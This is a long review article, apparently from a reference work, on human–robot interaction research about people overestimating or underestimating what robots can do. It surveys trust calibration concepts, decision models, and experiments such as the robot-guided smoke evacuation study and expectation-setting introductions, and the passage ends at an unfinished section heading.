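# How robots correct people's overestimates and underestimates of what they can do

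## What it means to misjudge a robot's abilities

People misjudge a robot's abilities when they give it tasks it will probably fail at or keep tasks it would have done well. This is a persistent problem in human–robot interaction, the branch of robotics that studies how people and robots work and communicate with one another. Some researchers have responded with robots that try to correct the error. Such a robot estimates what a person believes about its abilities, then moves, speaks, changes a display or picks its next task to make that belief more accurate.

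In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) describe people who underestimated a robot arm while clearing a table with it. The arm could handle every object on the table, but newcomers stopped it on its way to the wine glass because they feared the glass would fall and break. In *Trust and the Discrepancy Between Expectations and Actual Capabilities of Social Robots*, Malle, Fischer and colleagues warn about overestimates. People who give a robot a job beyond its abilities may discover its limits too late to avoid harm. They attribute much of the problem to surface features, such as a face or fluent speech, that raise expectations beyond what the robot can do.

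A failed attempt to correct people's estimates of a robot's abilities can be easy to miss, because people may rate a friendly robot more highly without having learned anything about what it can do. Anyone who tests such a robot therefore has to find out whether people now judge it more accurately or just like it more.

### Capability, trust and reliance

*True capability* is what a robot can do. Researchers usually state it as a probability of success at a given task. *Perceived capability* is what a person believes the robot can do. *Overtrust* is believing that the robot can do more than it can, or relying on it more than its ability warrants. *Undertrust* is believing that the robot can do less than it can, or relying on it less than its ability warrants. *Calibration* means raising or lowering perceived capability to match true capability.

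Perceived capability is one part of a person's *mental model* of a robot, which also includes what they think the robot is trying to achieve. Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2019), in *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, tested how much the other parts matter. They recruited 400 people for an online game with a simulated drone, which searched for targets in various kinds of weather and later mapped terrain and fought fires. In each round, the player could let the drone choose its destination or give up points to steer it. Players' ratings of the drone's capability and intentions both correlated strongly with their overall trust. But overall trust alone did not determine whether they let the drone choose. Their decisions also depended on what they thought the drone could do and how much risk they thought it would take.

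*Reliance* is the observable choice to let the robot do a task, as distinct from the attitude of trust. *When To Seek Help* (2024) fits a model to people who supervised a robot on a collecting task. In that model, supervisors with low trust let the robot proceed on easy trials with probability 0.97, almost as often as those with high trust. On hard trials, the probability was 0.43 for supervisors with low trust and 0.94 for those with high trust. Observing reliance only on the easy trials would therefore have revealed very little about trust.

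Most of this vocabulary comes from older research on automation such as autopilots and process controllers. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews that research and defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve a goal under uncertainty and vulnerability. It takes the idea of calibration from Muir (1987) and Lee and Moray (1994), and gives examples of both too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when a navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that might have helped them. The paper's advice to designers begins with "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust."

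Trust should match a robot's overall ability, but it should also have *resolution*, so that a large difference in ability produces a large difference in trust, and *specificity*, so that trust varies with the robot's ability at particular functions and moments. *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots* (Sanneman and Shah, 2020) gives the example of a semi-autonomous car trained on plenty of highway data but little city data. A driver who judges the car's average performance correctly but applies that average everywhere will overtrust the car in the city and undertrust it on the highway.

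### A delegation example

Suppose that a task pays +1 if the robot succeeds and −2 if it fails. The person can also do it alone for a certain 0.2, a low figure because the work costs time and effort. If the robot succeeds with probability p, delegating has an expected payoff of

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−2) = 3p − 2.

This exceeds 0.2 only when p is greater than 2.2/3, or about 0.73. Below that, the person should do the task alone.

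Suppose a person thinks the robot has a 0.85 chance of success when the true chance is 0.6. The person expects a payoff of 0.55 from delegating and so delegates, but the true expected payoff is −0.2. Overtrust lowers the expected payoff by 0.4 compared with doing the task alone. Another person thinks the chance is 0.7 when it is 0.9. This person expects only 0.1 from delegating, so they do the task themselves and get 0.2. Delegating would have yielded 0.7 on average, so undertrust lowers the expected payoff by 0.5.

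A person who believes the robot's capability is 0.6 when it is really 0.3 has made a bigger mistake than either of them, but loses nothing, because both numbers are below 0.73 and the person rightly keeps the task. An error affects the decision only if the believed and true capabilities are on opposite sides of the threshold. The expected loss is then three times the distance between the true capability and the threshold, however far off the belief was.

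That harmless error may still do damage on the next task, because the chance of success needed to justify letting the robot act depends on the stakes. In the table-clearing study, Chen and colleagues set the reward for a bottle at 1 if the robot succeeded and 0 if it dropped the bottle. The rewards were 2 and −4 for a can of fish and 3 and −9 for the wine glass, and the team received 0 if the person took over. By the same arithmetic as before, letting the robot act is the better choice for the bottle at any chance of success above zero, for the can above 0.67 and for the glass above 0.75. Someone who believes the chance is 0.7 will let the robot take the can but stop it at the glass. Real choices don't follow these thresholds exactly, and Chen and colleagues model the probability that the person lets the robot act as rising smoothly with the expected payoff.

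### Why more trust is not the aim

Suppose charm raises people's estimates of a robot's capability by 0.1. Someone who estimated 0.7 for a robot with a true capability of 0.9 now estimates 0.8, starts delegating, and gains. Someone who estimated 0.7 for a robot with a true capability of 0.6 also starts delegating, but loses 0.4 on every task. Chen and colleagues also found that more trust can make results worse, in simulations with a robot that would fail at the wine glass nine times in ten. Over 10,000 runs, a strategy that maximised people's trust earned the team an average of −1.65, while one that maximised the team's reward earned −1.36. In their survey of trust models, *Modeling Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, Rezaei Khavas, Ahmadzadeh and Robinette (2020) also conclude that designers should calibrate trust rather than maximise it.

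Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, point out that overestimating a robot at close quarters can lead to physical contact that the person did not expect, whereas underestimating it leaves useful abilities unused. People who expect little of a robot also give it few chances to show what it can do, so nothing corrects their estimate. In the example, the person who keeps the task never finds out that the robot succeeds nine times in ten.

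A measure of calibration therefore has to compare two quantities and show which is larger. *CRiDiT* (2026), a testbed for AI systems that monitor their users' trust, subtracts an estimate of the machine's trustworthiness from an estimate of the person's trust. A result above a chosen tolerance counts as overtrust, one below minus that tolerance as undertrust, and anything between as well calibrated. Designers can narrow the tolerance where the risks are higher. The delegation example shows a limit of any such rule, because the harmless error had a larger gap (0.3) than the harmful ones (0.25 and 0.2).

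Many studies don't do even this, because they ask only how much people trust a system. In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) use surveys about facial recognition and biometric payment to suggest how to interpret such ratings. They treat "I trust it completely" as a possible sign of overtrust and moderate-to-high trust as the sound range. This is a useful warning against aiming for the highest scores, but it can't replace measuring the system, because complete trust would be right for a robot that never failed at the task and moderate trust would be far too much for one that nearly always failed. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a study of explainable AI, describes calibration more generally as a relation between trust and capability that changes as people learn.

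### What a self-correcting robot has to do

A robot that is to correct people's misjudgements by itself needs to complete four steps.

1. Know its own ability: estimate its true capability at the task in hand.
2. Estimate the person's belief. For this it needs a *human belief model*, its own model of what the person thinks and of how new evidence changes it.
3. Choose a signal, or *communicative action*: an action taken at least partly to inform the person and not only to advance the task.
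4. Check the effect, by finding out whether the person's belief and choices have in fact improved.

Many systems do only some of these. The arm in Chen and colleagues' study infers how much people trust it from whether they intervene, and chooses objects accordingly, but its designers supply its success rates and assume that they stay constant. A robot that shows every user the same display makes no estimate of the person.

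The omissions matter because the steps depend on one another. A robot that misjudges its own ability will mislead people, and the better its signals work, the more firmly they will believe the wrong estimate. Even a correct estimate can become outdated. Pagliarani and colleagues note that a robot's software may improve while its user still goes by the first demonstration, or its hardware may wear while the user's confidence grows. Misreading the user does similar damage. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) proposes more frequent updates for a user who distrusts the robot, and warnings or requests for confirmation for one who trusts it too much. A robot that confuses the two will make each user's estimate of its ability less accurate.

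To check the effect, Pagliarani and colleagues recommend asking people to estimate quantities such as the robot's success rate and comparing the answers with measured values. They also recommend recording, in the same session, how often people intervene or avoid the robot. They suggest reporting overestimates and underestimates separately, because if half the people in a group are 0.25 too high and half are 0.25 too low, the average error is zero.

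### The mathematics behind the designs

*Bayesian updating* is a rule for changing a belief when evidence arrives. A person using it multiplies the probability of each possibility by how likely the evidence would be if that possibility were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose a person thinks a robot's success rate is equally likely to be 90% or 60%, which makes its perceived capability 0.75. If the robot then fails once, an event with a chance of 0.1 under the first possibility and 0.4 under the second, the probability of the 90% rate drops from 0.5 to 0.2, and perceived capability drops to 0.66. A success would have raised perceived capability only to 0.78. With the payoffs of the delegation example, the single failure is enough to make the person stop delegating.

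Real people may not follow the rule. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) models the trust of 39 people who worked with four simulated drones. Each success adds a weight to one total, each failure adds a weight to another, and predicted trust is the first total divided by the sum of both. For most participants, a failure weighed more than a success. In one illustration, Guo and Yang use weights of 20 for a success and 50 for a failure. With those weights, a person's trust in a robot that succeeds 80% of the time settles near 16/(16 + 10), or 0.62, however long the person watches. Read as a perceived chance of success, that is below the 0.73 threshold, so the person would keep refusing a robot that was worth using. In this model, experience alone never removes the error, which is an argument for robots that act to correct it.

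A *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, is a model for choosing actions when part of the situation is hidden. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen, 2022) illustrates it with two doors, one hiding a treasure with a reward of 10 and the other a tiger with a penalty of 100. Listening carries a penalty of 1 and gives the right answer 85% of the time. Opening a door at random has an expected reward of −45. Opening the door more likely to hide the treasure has an expected reward of −6.5 after one listen and about +6.7 after two that agree, so it is better to gather information first. A POMDP solver works out such a plan in advance. It keeps a probability for each hidden state, updates these by Bayes' rule, and finds the action with the best long-run reward for any set of probabilities. When a robot works with a person, the hidden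 state can be the person's belief about the robot, and instead of listening, the robot watches whether the person steps in. Most realistic problems are too hard to solve exactly, but *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes (POMDPs) and Robotics* (Kurniawati, 2021) describes sampling methods that find good approximate solutions.

*Trajectory optimisation* chooses a whole path at once. The designer picks a quantity to minimise, such as the energy a movement uses, and a computer searches for the path that minimises it among those that the laws of motion and the robot's physical limits allow. Kelly (2017), in *Transcription Methods for Trajectory Optimization*, compares the simplest method to aiming a cannon by guessing an angle and a quantity of powder, firing, seeing where the ball lands, and adjusting until it hits the target with as little powder as possible. The computer simulates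 the shots. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) uses the example of moving a robot arm between two positions while limiting the torque in its motors. To make a movement informative, a designer can add a term to the minimised quantity for what an onlooker will conclude from the movement. The search may stop at a path that is better only than similar paths, so Kelly advises running it from several starting guesses.

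## Why people misjudge: a talking kitchen robot and an emergency guide

Few people have worked with a robot, so most judge what one can do by how it looks and sounds, what they have seen in films, and how it compares with a person. In *Perceived Robot Capability*, Cha, Dragan and Srinivasa (2015) tested whether making a robot faster or having it talk changes those judgements. A year later, researchers at Georgia Tech filled a hallway with smoke to see whether people would follow a robot that had just got lost.

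### How speed and speech change people's estimates

Cha and colleagues separate physical capability, such as doing laundry, from social capability, such as understanding what someone is talking about. Each consists of individual skills, like folding clothes or telling jokes. When a robot gains a skill, people's estimate of its overall capability rises only if they notice the skill and think it matters. A robot with new microphones looks the same, so people may miss the improvement. They can also overestimate the robot if they take a social skill as a sign of physical ones.

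To measure perceived physical capability, Cha and colleagues listed 14 household tasks, from taking out the trash to child care. People rated, on a 7-point scale, how strongly they agreed that the robot could do each one. A similar list covered social abilities, such as following a conversation.

In the first of two online studies, participants watched two videos of a robot fetching a microwave meal while an actor washed dishes beside it. The robot took 2.3 minutes in one video and half that in the other. Doubling the speed raised the average physical rating only from 3.66 to 4.00. Participants noticed the difference, but some said the robot was still too slow, and others said its speed had no bearing on other tasks. Cha and colleagues use the term *under-perception* for cases where people's estimates don't reflect a real improvement.

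The evidence for this is thin. Cha and colleagues report that all 20 people they recruited passed the attention checks, but then count 14 participants and report a statistical test that implies 26. The test's threshold for a negligible difference is 0.3 points, but the two averages differ by 0.34. When participants had to say which robot was more capable, they picked the faster one 52% of the time and the slower one 30%. Even a solid result wouldn't show that people underestimated the robot. Fetching a meal twice as fast doesn't make a robot better at laundry or child care, so people who didn't rate the faster robot higher on those tasks may have been right.

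In the second, larger study, Cha and colleagues recruited 225 people and analysed the answers of 186, each of whom watched two of eight videos of the same errand. The robot either fetched the meal or dropped it on the floor. It also either kept silent, warned the actor that it was about to move, chatted about a basketball game, or both warned and chatted.

People took the robot's speech as evidence of physical skill, although talking gave it no new physical ability. Speech raised the average rating of its physical capability from 4.35 to 4.74. Fetching the meal instead of dropping it raised that rating from 4.04 to 5.30, so speech had almost a third of the effect of doing the job. Speech also raised ratings of social capability from 2.02 to 4.92, but dropping the meal made no significant difference to those, so people did not take clumsiness as evidence of poor social skill.

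Cha and colleagues call this *over-perception*, and it fits Malle and colleagues' warning about fluent speech. The study shows that speech changes people's estimates for a bad reason. But nobody measured how many of the 14 tasks the robot could do, so we don't know whether 4.35 or 4.74 was closer to the truth. I would be surprised if it were 4.74.

Cha and colleagues showed people videos of the robot instead of having them meet it, partly because it could not fetch the meal reliably. Yet viewers rated even the silent version's abilities above the middle of the scale, on a list of tasks that included lawn work and pet care.

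The kind of speech also affected ratings. When the robot succeeded, viewers rated its physical capability 5.59 if it had made small talk and 5.18 if it had given warnings. When it dropped the meal, it scored lower after small talk (3.93) than after warnings (4.14). Viewers' comments suggest that small talk had led them to expect a more capable machine, and that its failure even to acknowledge the dropped meal clashed with its human-like conversation. One viewer said the warnings "revealed its limitations", and those who had heard them were less surprised by the accident.

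The reversal may be chance, since the gap after a failure is only 0.21 points and Cha and colleagues found no significant interaction between the factors. If it is real, it favours the warnings, because they made ratings steadier. The same robot appeared in every video, so its capability never changed, but a single success or failure moved its rating by 1.66 points after small talk and by 1.04 after warnings. Several participants also found the warnings tiresome, so a designer who went by how much people enjoyed the robot's company might well remove them.

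### What people infer from a robot's appearance

A robot's looks can raise expectations before it does anything. Kopecka and Such (2025), in *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, showed each of 180 people in the UK a picture of one of three robots. The robots were a wheeled machine with a single arm, the small humanoid Nao, and Nadine, which looks like a woman. In a standard database, they score about 10, 46 and 97 out of 100 for human-likeness. Participants read that the robot helped with household chores, then wrote how they would expect it to explain ten of its actions.

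In most of the 1,800 explanations, people described the robot as perceiving, wanting or thinking, whichever picture they had seen. These explanations were more common when the robot was more human-like. Few people mentioned feelings or an ability to choose between alternatives.

Some of these attributions are accurate. Kopecka and Such count "The fridge was empty" as an attribution of perception, and a robot with a camera can detect an empty fridge. The increase in attributions with human-likeness is better evidence of misjudgement, because the three groups read the same text and only the picture differed. But each level had only one robot, so some other difference between the pictures could explain the increase. *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality* (Wang, Phatak and colleagues, 2026) describes a clearer error. People tend to assume that a robot sees as widely as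 they do, across more than 180 degrees, but the humanoid robot Pepper has a field of view of 54.4 degrees.

People who see more of a mind in a robot don't necessarily rely on it much more. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked people to tell enemy combatants from civilians in a simulation and then gave them a robot's opinion. Participants trusted the most human-like robot only modestly more than the least human-like one. Yet they reversed their judgements when a robot disagreed with them at random, whatever it looked like, so their deference must have come from something other than seeing a mind in the robot.

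### Following a robot through smoke

The best-known evidence of such deference comes from Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*. They recruited 42 volunteers, mostly students, for what seemed to be a reading test. Each volunteer followed a robot labeled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room while a hidden researcher steered it. In the main experiment, the robot guided half the volunteers efficiently but led the other half into the wrong room, where it circled twice before moving on.

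While each volunteer was reading behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, the robot was lit up in red and its arms were pointing to an exit at the back of the building. The entrance they had used, which was marked with exit signs, was in another direction.

All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot. Engadget's *humans trust this emergency robot more than common sense* (2016) reports that 30 people started, but two never left the room and the researchers excluded two more. The researchers had expected the robot's earlier mistakes to discourage people from following it, because mistakes had done so in simulations. In an online maze that Robinette and two colleagues presented as an emergency, one failure by the robot halved people's willingness to follow it again.

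The researchers then tried more serious failures on the remaining 16 volunteers. For some, the robot stopped on the way to the conference room and an experimenter announced that it had broken down. *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2018) reports that 27 of the 29 people who saw a faulty version of the robot followed it or stood beside it in the emergency. Robinette gave R&D World slightly different totals for all 42 volunteers, saying that 37 followed the robot, two waited with it and three left by the marked exit.

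Only mistakes during the emergency made people hesitate. The robot pointed six volunteers to a dark room with furniture blocking the way in. Two squeezed past the furniture into the room, two stood beside the robot until the researchers fetched them, and two left by the marked exit, according to Gizmodo. All six said afterwards that they would not trust the robot again.

### Did they overtrust it?

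Following the robot was the better choice if the exit it pointed to was more likely to be safe than the way back. The smoke was in the hallway the volunteers had come through, and in the main experiment the robot pointed to a real exit, so even someone with a low opinion of the robot could reasonably have followed it. A robot that is bad at finding a meeting room may still be able to find the exits. The dark room is a much clearer case of overtrust, but only six people faced it and two went in.

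In the main experiment, everyone followed the robot, whether they had seen a good or a bad demonstration. Because they all acted the same way, the experiment can't show whether the demonstration changed their confidence in the robot. The easy trials in *When To Seek Help* similarly hid the difference between supervisors with high and low trust.

The volunteers' own explanations leave it unclear why they followed the robot. Some said they followed it because of its sign. When the researchers asked whether they had trusted the robot, 81% said that following it meant they had. Wagner and colleagues suspect that these people based their answer on what they had just done. Most had noticed the robot's earlier mistake. Many had not noticed the exit sign and had focused almost entirely on the robot.

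Because of that last observation, Wagner and colleagues call it "open to debate" whether trust played any part in their main result. By their definition, a person who trusts a robot accepts a risk they could have avoided, so someone who sees no other way out isn't trusting it. Something similar happened in the online experiments when the researchers offered a bonus of up to $1 for leaving the maze quickly. People whose robot had guided them badly said they no longer trusted it, but many used it again because they thought it better than having no guide.

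The volunteers may also have trusted the experimenters. Some treated the danger as part of the study, and others saw and smelled the smoke without feeling threatened. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the 2016 paper suggests that people may have followed the robot out of politeness, or because they thought they had to in order to finish the experiment. A person who assumes that a university won't let them be harmed can feel safe following almost any instruction, so their obedience is weak evidence of what they think of the robot.

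Other explanations assume that participants were really afraid. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) gives the researchers' guess that the robot became an authority figure under the time pressure of the emergency. Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021), in *The Development of Overtrust*, suggest that people in danger may hand responsibility to the robot. Both ideas would explain why simulated robots lost followers but the real one did not. However, Wagner's slides, *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, report that participants rated the emergency low on realism, so fear is a doubtful explanation for most of them.

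A field study by Booth and colleagues avoids the problem of trust in the experimenters, because its participants didn't know they were in an experiment. A robot waited outside a locked student dormitory and asked passers-by to let it in. As Wagner and colleagues recount, people who were alone let it in about 80% of the time when it posed as a food-delivery robot. Fifteen people said they had thought it might be carrying a bomb, and thirteen of those let it in anyway. A robot that inferred people's beliefs only from whether they complied would have concluded that all thirteen trusted it.

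### Physical presence and later experiments

The robot's physical presence may explain part of the gap between the building and the simulations. In an earlier experiment that Wagner and colleagues describe, people threw books in the trash when a robot in the same room told them to, but not when it gave the instruction over video. In *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (2026), people who worked with robots in a real room based their trust partly on the robots' physical presence, and those in a virtual room on how reliable the robots' alerts were. Holbrook and colleagues, however, found that a robot's advice influenced people no more in person than on a screen. Presence may matter more when a robot asks someone to do something than when it offers an opinion.

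No one seems to have published a direct replication of the building experiment. Nayyar, Paik and colleagues ran another physical evacuation with 14 people, but used the recordings to predict how evacuees move (*Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments*, 2023). Wagner's group acknowledged in *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) that the effects of people's prior attitudes, the type of emergency and the robot's human-likeness "remain speculative". The group moved to virtual reality partly because it is hard to stage a convincing emergency in a real building.

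*Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2023) describes a virtual experiment that addresses several of the objections. The robot first invites participants to explore a building on their own and tells them that they may leave by any visible exit. In a second building, it makes two obvious navigation errors before a gunman attacks. For one group, the robot then switches itself off, which shows what people do without guidance. For the others, it recommends hiding and then tries to lead them towards a distant exit near the gunman, past closer exits that others have used to escape, so following it would clearly be a mistake. Holbrook and colleagues say that participants take the crisis seriously and behave much as people did in earlier physical experiments, but they give no figures for how many follow the robot.

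Robinette and colleagues concluded that a robot in a dangerous situation must either work perfectly or make it clear when it is malfunctioning. Their experiment shows how hard it is to make a malfunction clear. Minutes before the alarm, an experimenter told some volunteers that the robot had broken down. When it then lit up and pointed to an exit, it seemed to be working again, and they followed it.

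## Setting expectations before the robot is used

The simplest way to correct misjudgements of a robot's abilities is to tell people what it can do before they use it. A leaflet, a video or a short talk may be enough, and the robot doesn't need a model of its user.

*Warning* (Schramm, Dufault and Young, 2020) uses the term *expectation discrepancy* for a mismatch between what people expect of a robot and what it can do. People who notice that the robot falls short feel disappointed, and people who don't notice trust it too much. *Expecting the Expected* (Berzuk, Simon and Young, 2025) provides a model of how people form expectations and a taxonomy of those expectations, so that designers can work out what people are likely to expect of a particular robot. Experiments on introductions have mostly measured how pleased people are afterwards, but an introduction could spare people disappointment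 and still leave them trusting the robot too much.

### Should an introduction promise much or little?

There are two psychological reasons to promise a lot. In a *self-fulfilling prophecy*, an expectation changes how people behave, and their behaviour brings about what they expected. Someone who believes a robot pet is responsive may play with it more patiently and so get more responses. *Confirmation bias* is people's tendency to look for evidence that fits what they already believe, so a person with high hopes may notice the robot's successes and overlook its failures. The reason to promise little is that people judge a robot against their expectations, so the same behaviour will disappoint those who expected more.

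Paepcke and Takayama (2010), in *Judging a bot by its cover*, tested these predictions with 24 people and two robot pets, the dinosaur Pleo and the dog AIBO. Each person received a description that set high or low expectations, then met one of the robots. The descriptions changed what people first believed about the robot's abilities. After the meeting, people with low expectations were less disappointed than those with high expectations and rated the robot as more competent, contrary to what would be expected from a self-fulfilling prophecy or confirmation bias.

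The study had only 24 people, about 12 for each kind of description and six for each combination of description and robot. With two groups of 12, a real difference must be about 1.2 standard deviations to have an 80% chance of being detected, which is very large for an experiment of this kind. Smaller effects tend to reach significance only when chance exaggerates them, so the true advantage of low expectations is probably smaller than the one in the study. With other robots and other people, low expectations may even be a disadvantage. *Expectation setting and personality attribution in HRI* (2014), from the University of Twente, reports that people rated a robot better when they had high expectations of it. Rutjes (2013) reports the same result in *Expectations and Human-Robot Interaction*, a student thesis from the same university, but the two may not be independent.

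In a later experiment, low expectations worked better when the robot made mistakes. In *Robot Errors in Proximate HRI*, Washburn, Riek and colleagues described a mobile robot's abilities to 35 people as either low or high, then had them hang a banner with it. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Robotic etiquette*, the researchers had programmed the robot to make mistakes such as dropping its end. People with low expectations came to see the robot as more reliable and trusted it more, while those with high expectations came to see it as less reliable and their trust didn't change. Trust also recovered more after the first error in the group with low expectations.

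Much of this would be expected if both groups were simply learning. If one person overestimates a robot and another underestimates it, their estimates should move towards each other as they watch it. A failure should also matter less to someone who was prepared for it. If a robot's success rate is again either 90% or 60%, a person who gives the higher rate a probability of 0.8 has a perceived capability of 0.84, which falls to 0.75 after one failure. For a person who gives it a probability of 0.2, perceived capability falls from 0.66 to 0.62. The changes that Washburn and colleagues report therefore can't show which group ended up closer to the truth.

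### Low expectations are not accurate ones

In Paepcke and Takayama's study, people who expected less of the robot ended up rating it as more competent. If those ratings reflect what people thought the robot could do, a modest introduction meant to prevent overtrust may lower perceived capability at first and then raise it once people start using the robot. The ratings may instead mean something like "competent for a toy", in which case they reveal little about perceived capability. Either way, neither disappointment nor a competence rating shows whose estimate was more accurate.

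Low expectations can also cause problems. In the delegation example, the person who underestimates the robot will never be disappointed, but they keep doing a task worth delegating.

A warning about a specific difficulty is more informative than a general instruction to expect little. Lee, Kiesler and colleagues (2010), in *Gracefully Mitigating Breakdowns in Robotic Services*, tested such a warning in an online survey of 317 people. Participants read about someone who asks a robot for a Coke and gets a Sprite. In some versions, the robot first warns that "it might be hard to identify Coke from other sodas." People who read the warning rated the task as harder for the robot, so they had taken it in. The warning also raised ratings of the robot after its mistake, from 3.03 to 3.27 for competence, 2.73 to 3.01 for trust and 3.28 to 3.61 for liking, all on 5-point scales.

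The warning made almost no difference to whether people thought Chris would use the service again (2.97 with it and 2.94 without), which was the closest the survey came to measuring reliance. Ratings of the robot's competence rose from 2.99 to 3.27 when it apologised after the mistake, slightly more than they rose with the warning. But an apology contains almost no information about how well a robot can tell one can from another. People seem to have rated a polite robot as more competent, so a rise in this score is poor evidence that the warning made their judgments of the robot more accurate.

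### Explaining a failure: Furhat and Pepper

In *Expectations, Explanations, and Embodiment*, Yadollahi, Doğan and colleagues (2025) looked at what happens when a robot fails and then explains why. They used two robots, Furhat and Pepper. Furhat stays in one place and has a projected face that can raise its eyebrows and move its mouth. Pepper has arms and a wheeled base, but its face doesn't move.

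The researchers first checked that short videos could set expectations. Each of 200 people watched one robot working in a restaurant, either Pepper as a waiter or Furhat asking customers about their visit. In one version everything went well, and in the other the robot misunderstood people, behaved rudely and shut down halfway through. Viewers then rated, on 7-point scales, how well the robot could perceive and interpret its surroundings and how expressive it was. For Furhat, the median perception rating was 4.0 after the good video and 2.85 after the bad one. For Pepper, the medians were 3.71 and 2.71.

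In the main study, 415 other people watched one of these videos and then a second one, in which the same robot failed three times in a museum. Both robots looked the wrong way while speaking and talked over a visitor. Furhat's speech then became garbled, while Pepper dropped an object. For half the viewers, the robot apologised after each failure and gave a one-sentence reason.

Among people who heard Furhat's explanations, those who had first seen the bad video rated the robot's expressiveness significantly higher than those who had first seen the good video. They were also more satisfied with the explanations (median 3.56 versus 3.25 on a 5-point scale). Yadollahi and colleagues conclude that explanations help most when expectations are low. For Pepper, neither the first video nor the explanations made a significant difference.

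Even the Furhat result is fragile. Both groups have a median expressiveness rating of 3.0, so the size of the difference is unclear. The researchers also report that explanations improved ratings of Furhat's perception, but their overall test found no significant difference in those ratings among the four groups (p = 0.23).

Yadollahi and colleagues offer several reasons why the explanations had so little effect for Pepper. Dropping an object is more disruptive than garbled speech, and a sentence of apology may not make up for it. A spoken explanation may also suit a robot with an expressive face better than one that communicates with its whole body. The experiment can't separate these reasons because the two robots differed in their bodies, jobs and failures.

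The choice of measures may also have hidden an effect. Pepper said it dropped the object because the object was too heavy to carry, which is information about what its arms can do. The questionnaire had items on moving about and handling objects, but the researchers left them out of the analysis for both robots because Furhat can't move. If viewers did learn that Pepper was weak, the remaining ratings of perception and expressiveness would hardly show it.

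Learning the explanation for the robot's failures would not have made viewers more accurate, because the researchers had scripted the failures and supplied the reasons. Viewers who believed the explanation would have been wrong about why the robot failed, and might have rated it more highly as a result. A study of calibration would need to show real failures, give their true causes, and ask viewers to predict which objects the robot could carry next.

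The first video's influence also seems to have been short-lived. It shifted ratings of perception by a point or more when people gave them immediately. But among people who then saw the robot fail without explanation, ratings did not differ significantly between those who had watched the good video and those who had watched the bad one. The failure they had just seen apparently affected their ratings more than the first video did.

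### Children who expected a conversation

In *Expectation Management in Child-Robot Interaction*, Ligthart, Blanson Henkemans and colleagues (2017) describe an introduction that did not give children an accurate idea of what a robot could do. They were developing the robot, based on the small humanoid Nao, to help children manage type 1 diabetes. At a camp for 21 children aged 8 to 11, they used drawing, storytelling and interviews to find out what the children expected of it. The children hoped it would help them prick their fingers and inject insulin, although its physical limits were obvious. They also expected it to detect their feelings and talk about anything they liked.

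The researchers then gave 13 children a digital diary to use at home for three weeks, in which an animated version of the robot responded to their entries. Each child first had an hour-long session at the hospital, where the researchers explained that the real robot would not come home with them and that they couldn't chat freely with the animated one. Even so, four children said afterwards that they had expected something different. One had expected to take the robot home, and another to chat with it. The other two had hoped for deeper or more frequent exchanges.

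These four were less motivated to use the diary than the other nine, felt less connected to the character and saw it as less social. They also tended to write less. Ligthart and colleagues warn against treating this as causal evidence, and low motivation could well explain the reported mismatches instead. The mismatches emerged only in the final interviews, when a child who had found the diary dull had a reason to say it wasn't what they had expected.

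The introduction had one obvious gap. A server error kept the animated character out of the first sessions, so the researchers left it out of all of them, and the children only heard about it. Ligthart and colleagues think that trying it out would probably have prevented the misunderstandings. They propose three strategies:

1. Designers should look for mistaken expectations throughout a project. They can study expectations in a pilot, avoid overselling the robot when recruiting, show users which functions are present and which are missing, and check for mismatches when they evaluate the results.
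2. Schools and researchers should teach children more about what robots and other smart technology can and can't do. The team offers free robotics lessons to schools that take part in its studies.
3. Robots should take on some of the work themselves, starting with a playful tutorial in which the robot teaches children how to communicate with it. A more advanced robot would keep a model of what its user expects and watch for signs of surprise or confusion.

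The team did not test any of the three. People who support children who have language disorders or have experienced forced migration give similar advice in *Designing Social Robots for Inclusive Child Wellbeing Assessment* (2026). They recommend letting children get to know a robot before it asks about their wellbeing, perhaps through a short video from the robot's point of view.

### Meeting a robot's limits before using it alone

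Drivers of partly automated cars mostly learn what the car can't do by watching it fail on their first few drives. Pagliarani and colleagues argue that robot makers should instead provide *capability onboarding*, a set of structured first sessions in which people experience a robot's limits before they use it unsupervised. Showing the conditions in which the robot may fail should reduce overtrust, and demonstrating what it does well should reduce undertrust. *Humanoid Factors* (2026) also argues for standard onboarding, with statements of what the robot can do, success rates and demonstrations of unusual cases.

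*Humanoid Factors* asserts that even limited guidance of this kind can substantially improve calibration. Pagliarani and colleagues propose a version of it but report no trial. They cite the finding that setting low expectations leads to less disappointment and better appraisals than overselling, but that is evidence about people's satisfaction rather than their calibration.

Indirect evidence is mixed on whether a first session with a robot makes people's estimates of its abilities more accurate. The idea fits Ligthart and colleagues' view that the children needed to try the animated character for themselves. But the volunteers in the smoke-filled building followed their guide robot even though they had seen it go wrong minutes earlier. Pagliarani and colleagues also mention a caregiving study in which one brief encounter with a soft robotic gripper increased people's trust in robots. A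 first session could likewise raise trust without teaching people where the robot fails. To test this, a trial would have to compare people's estimates with the robot's measured success rates, including on tasks the session didn't cover.

### One introduction for different people

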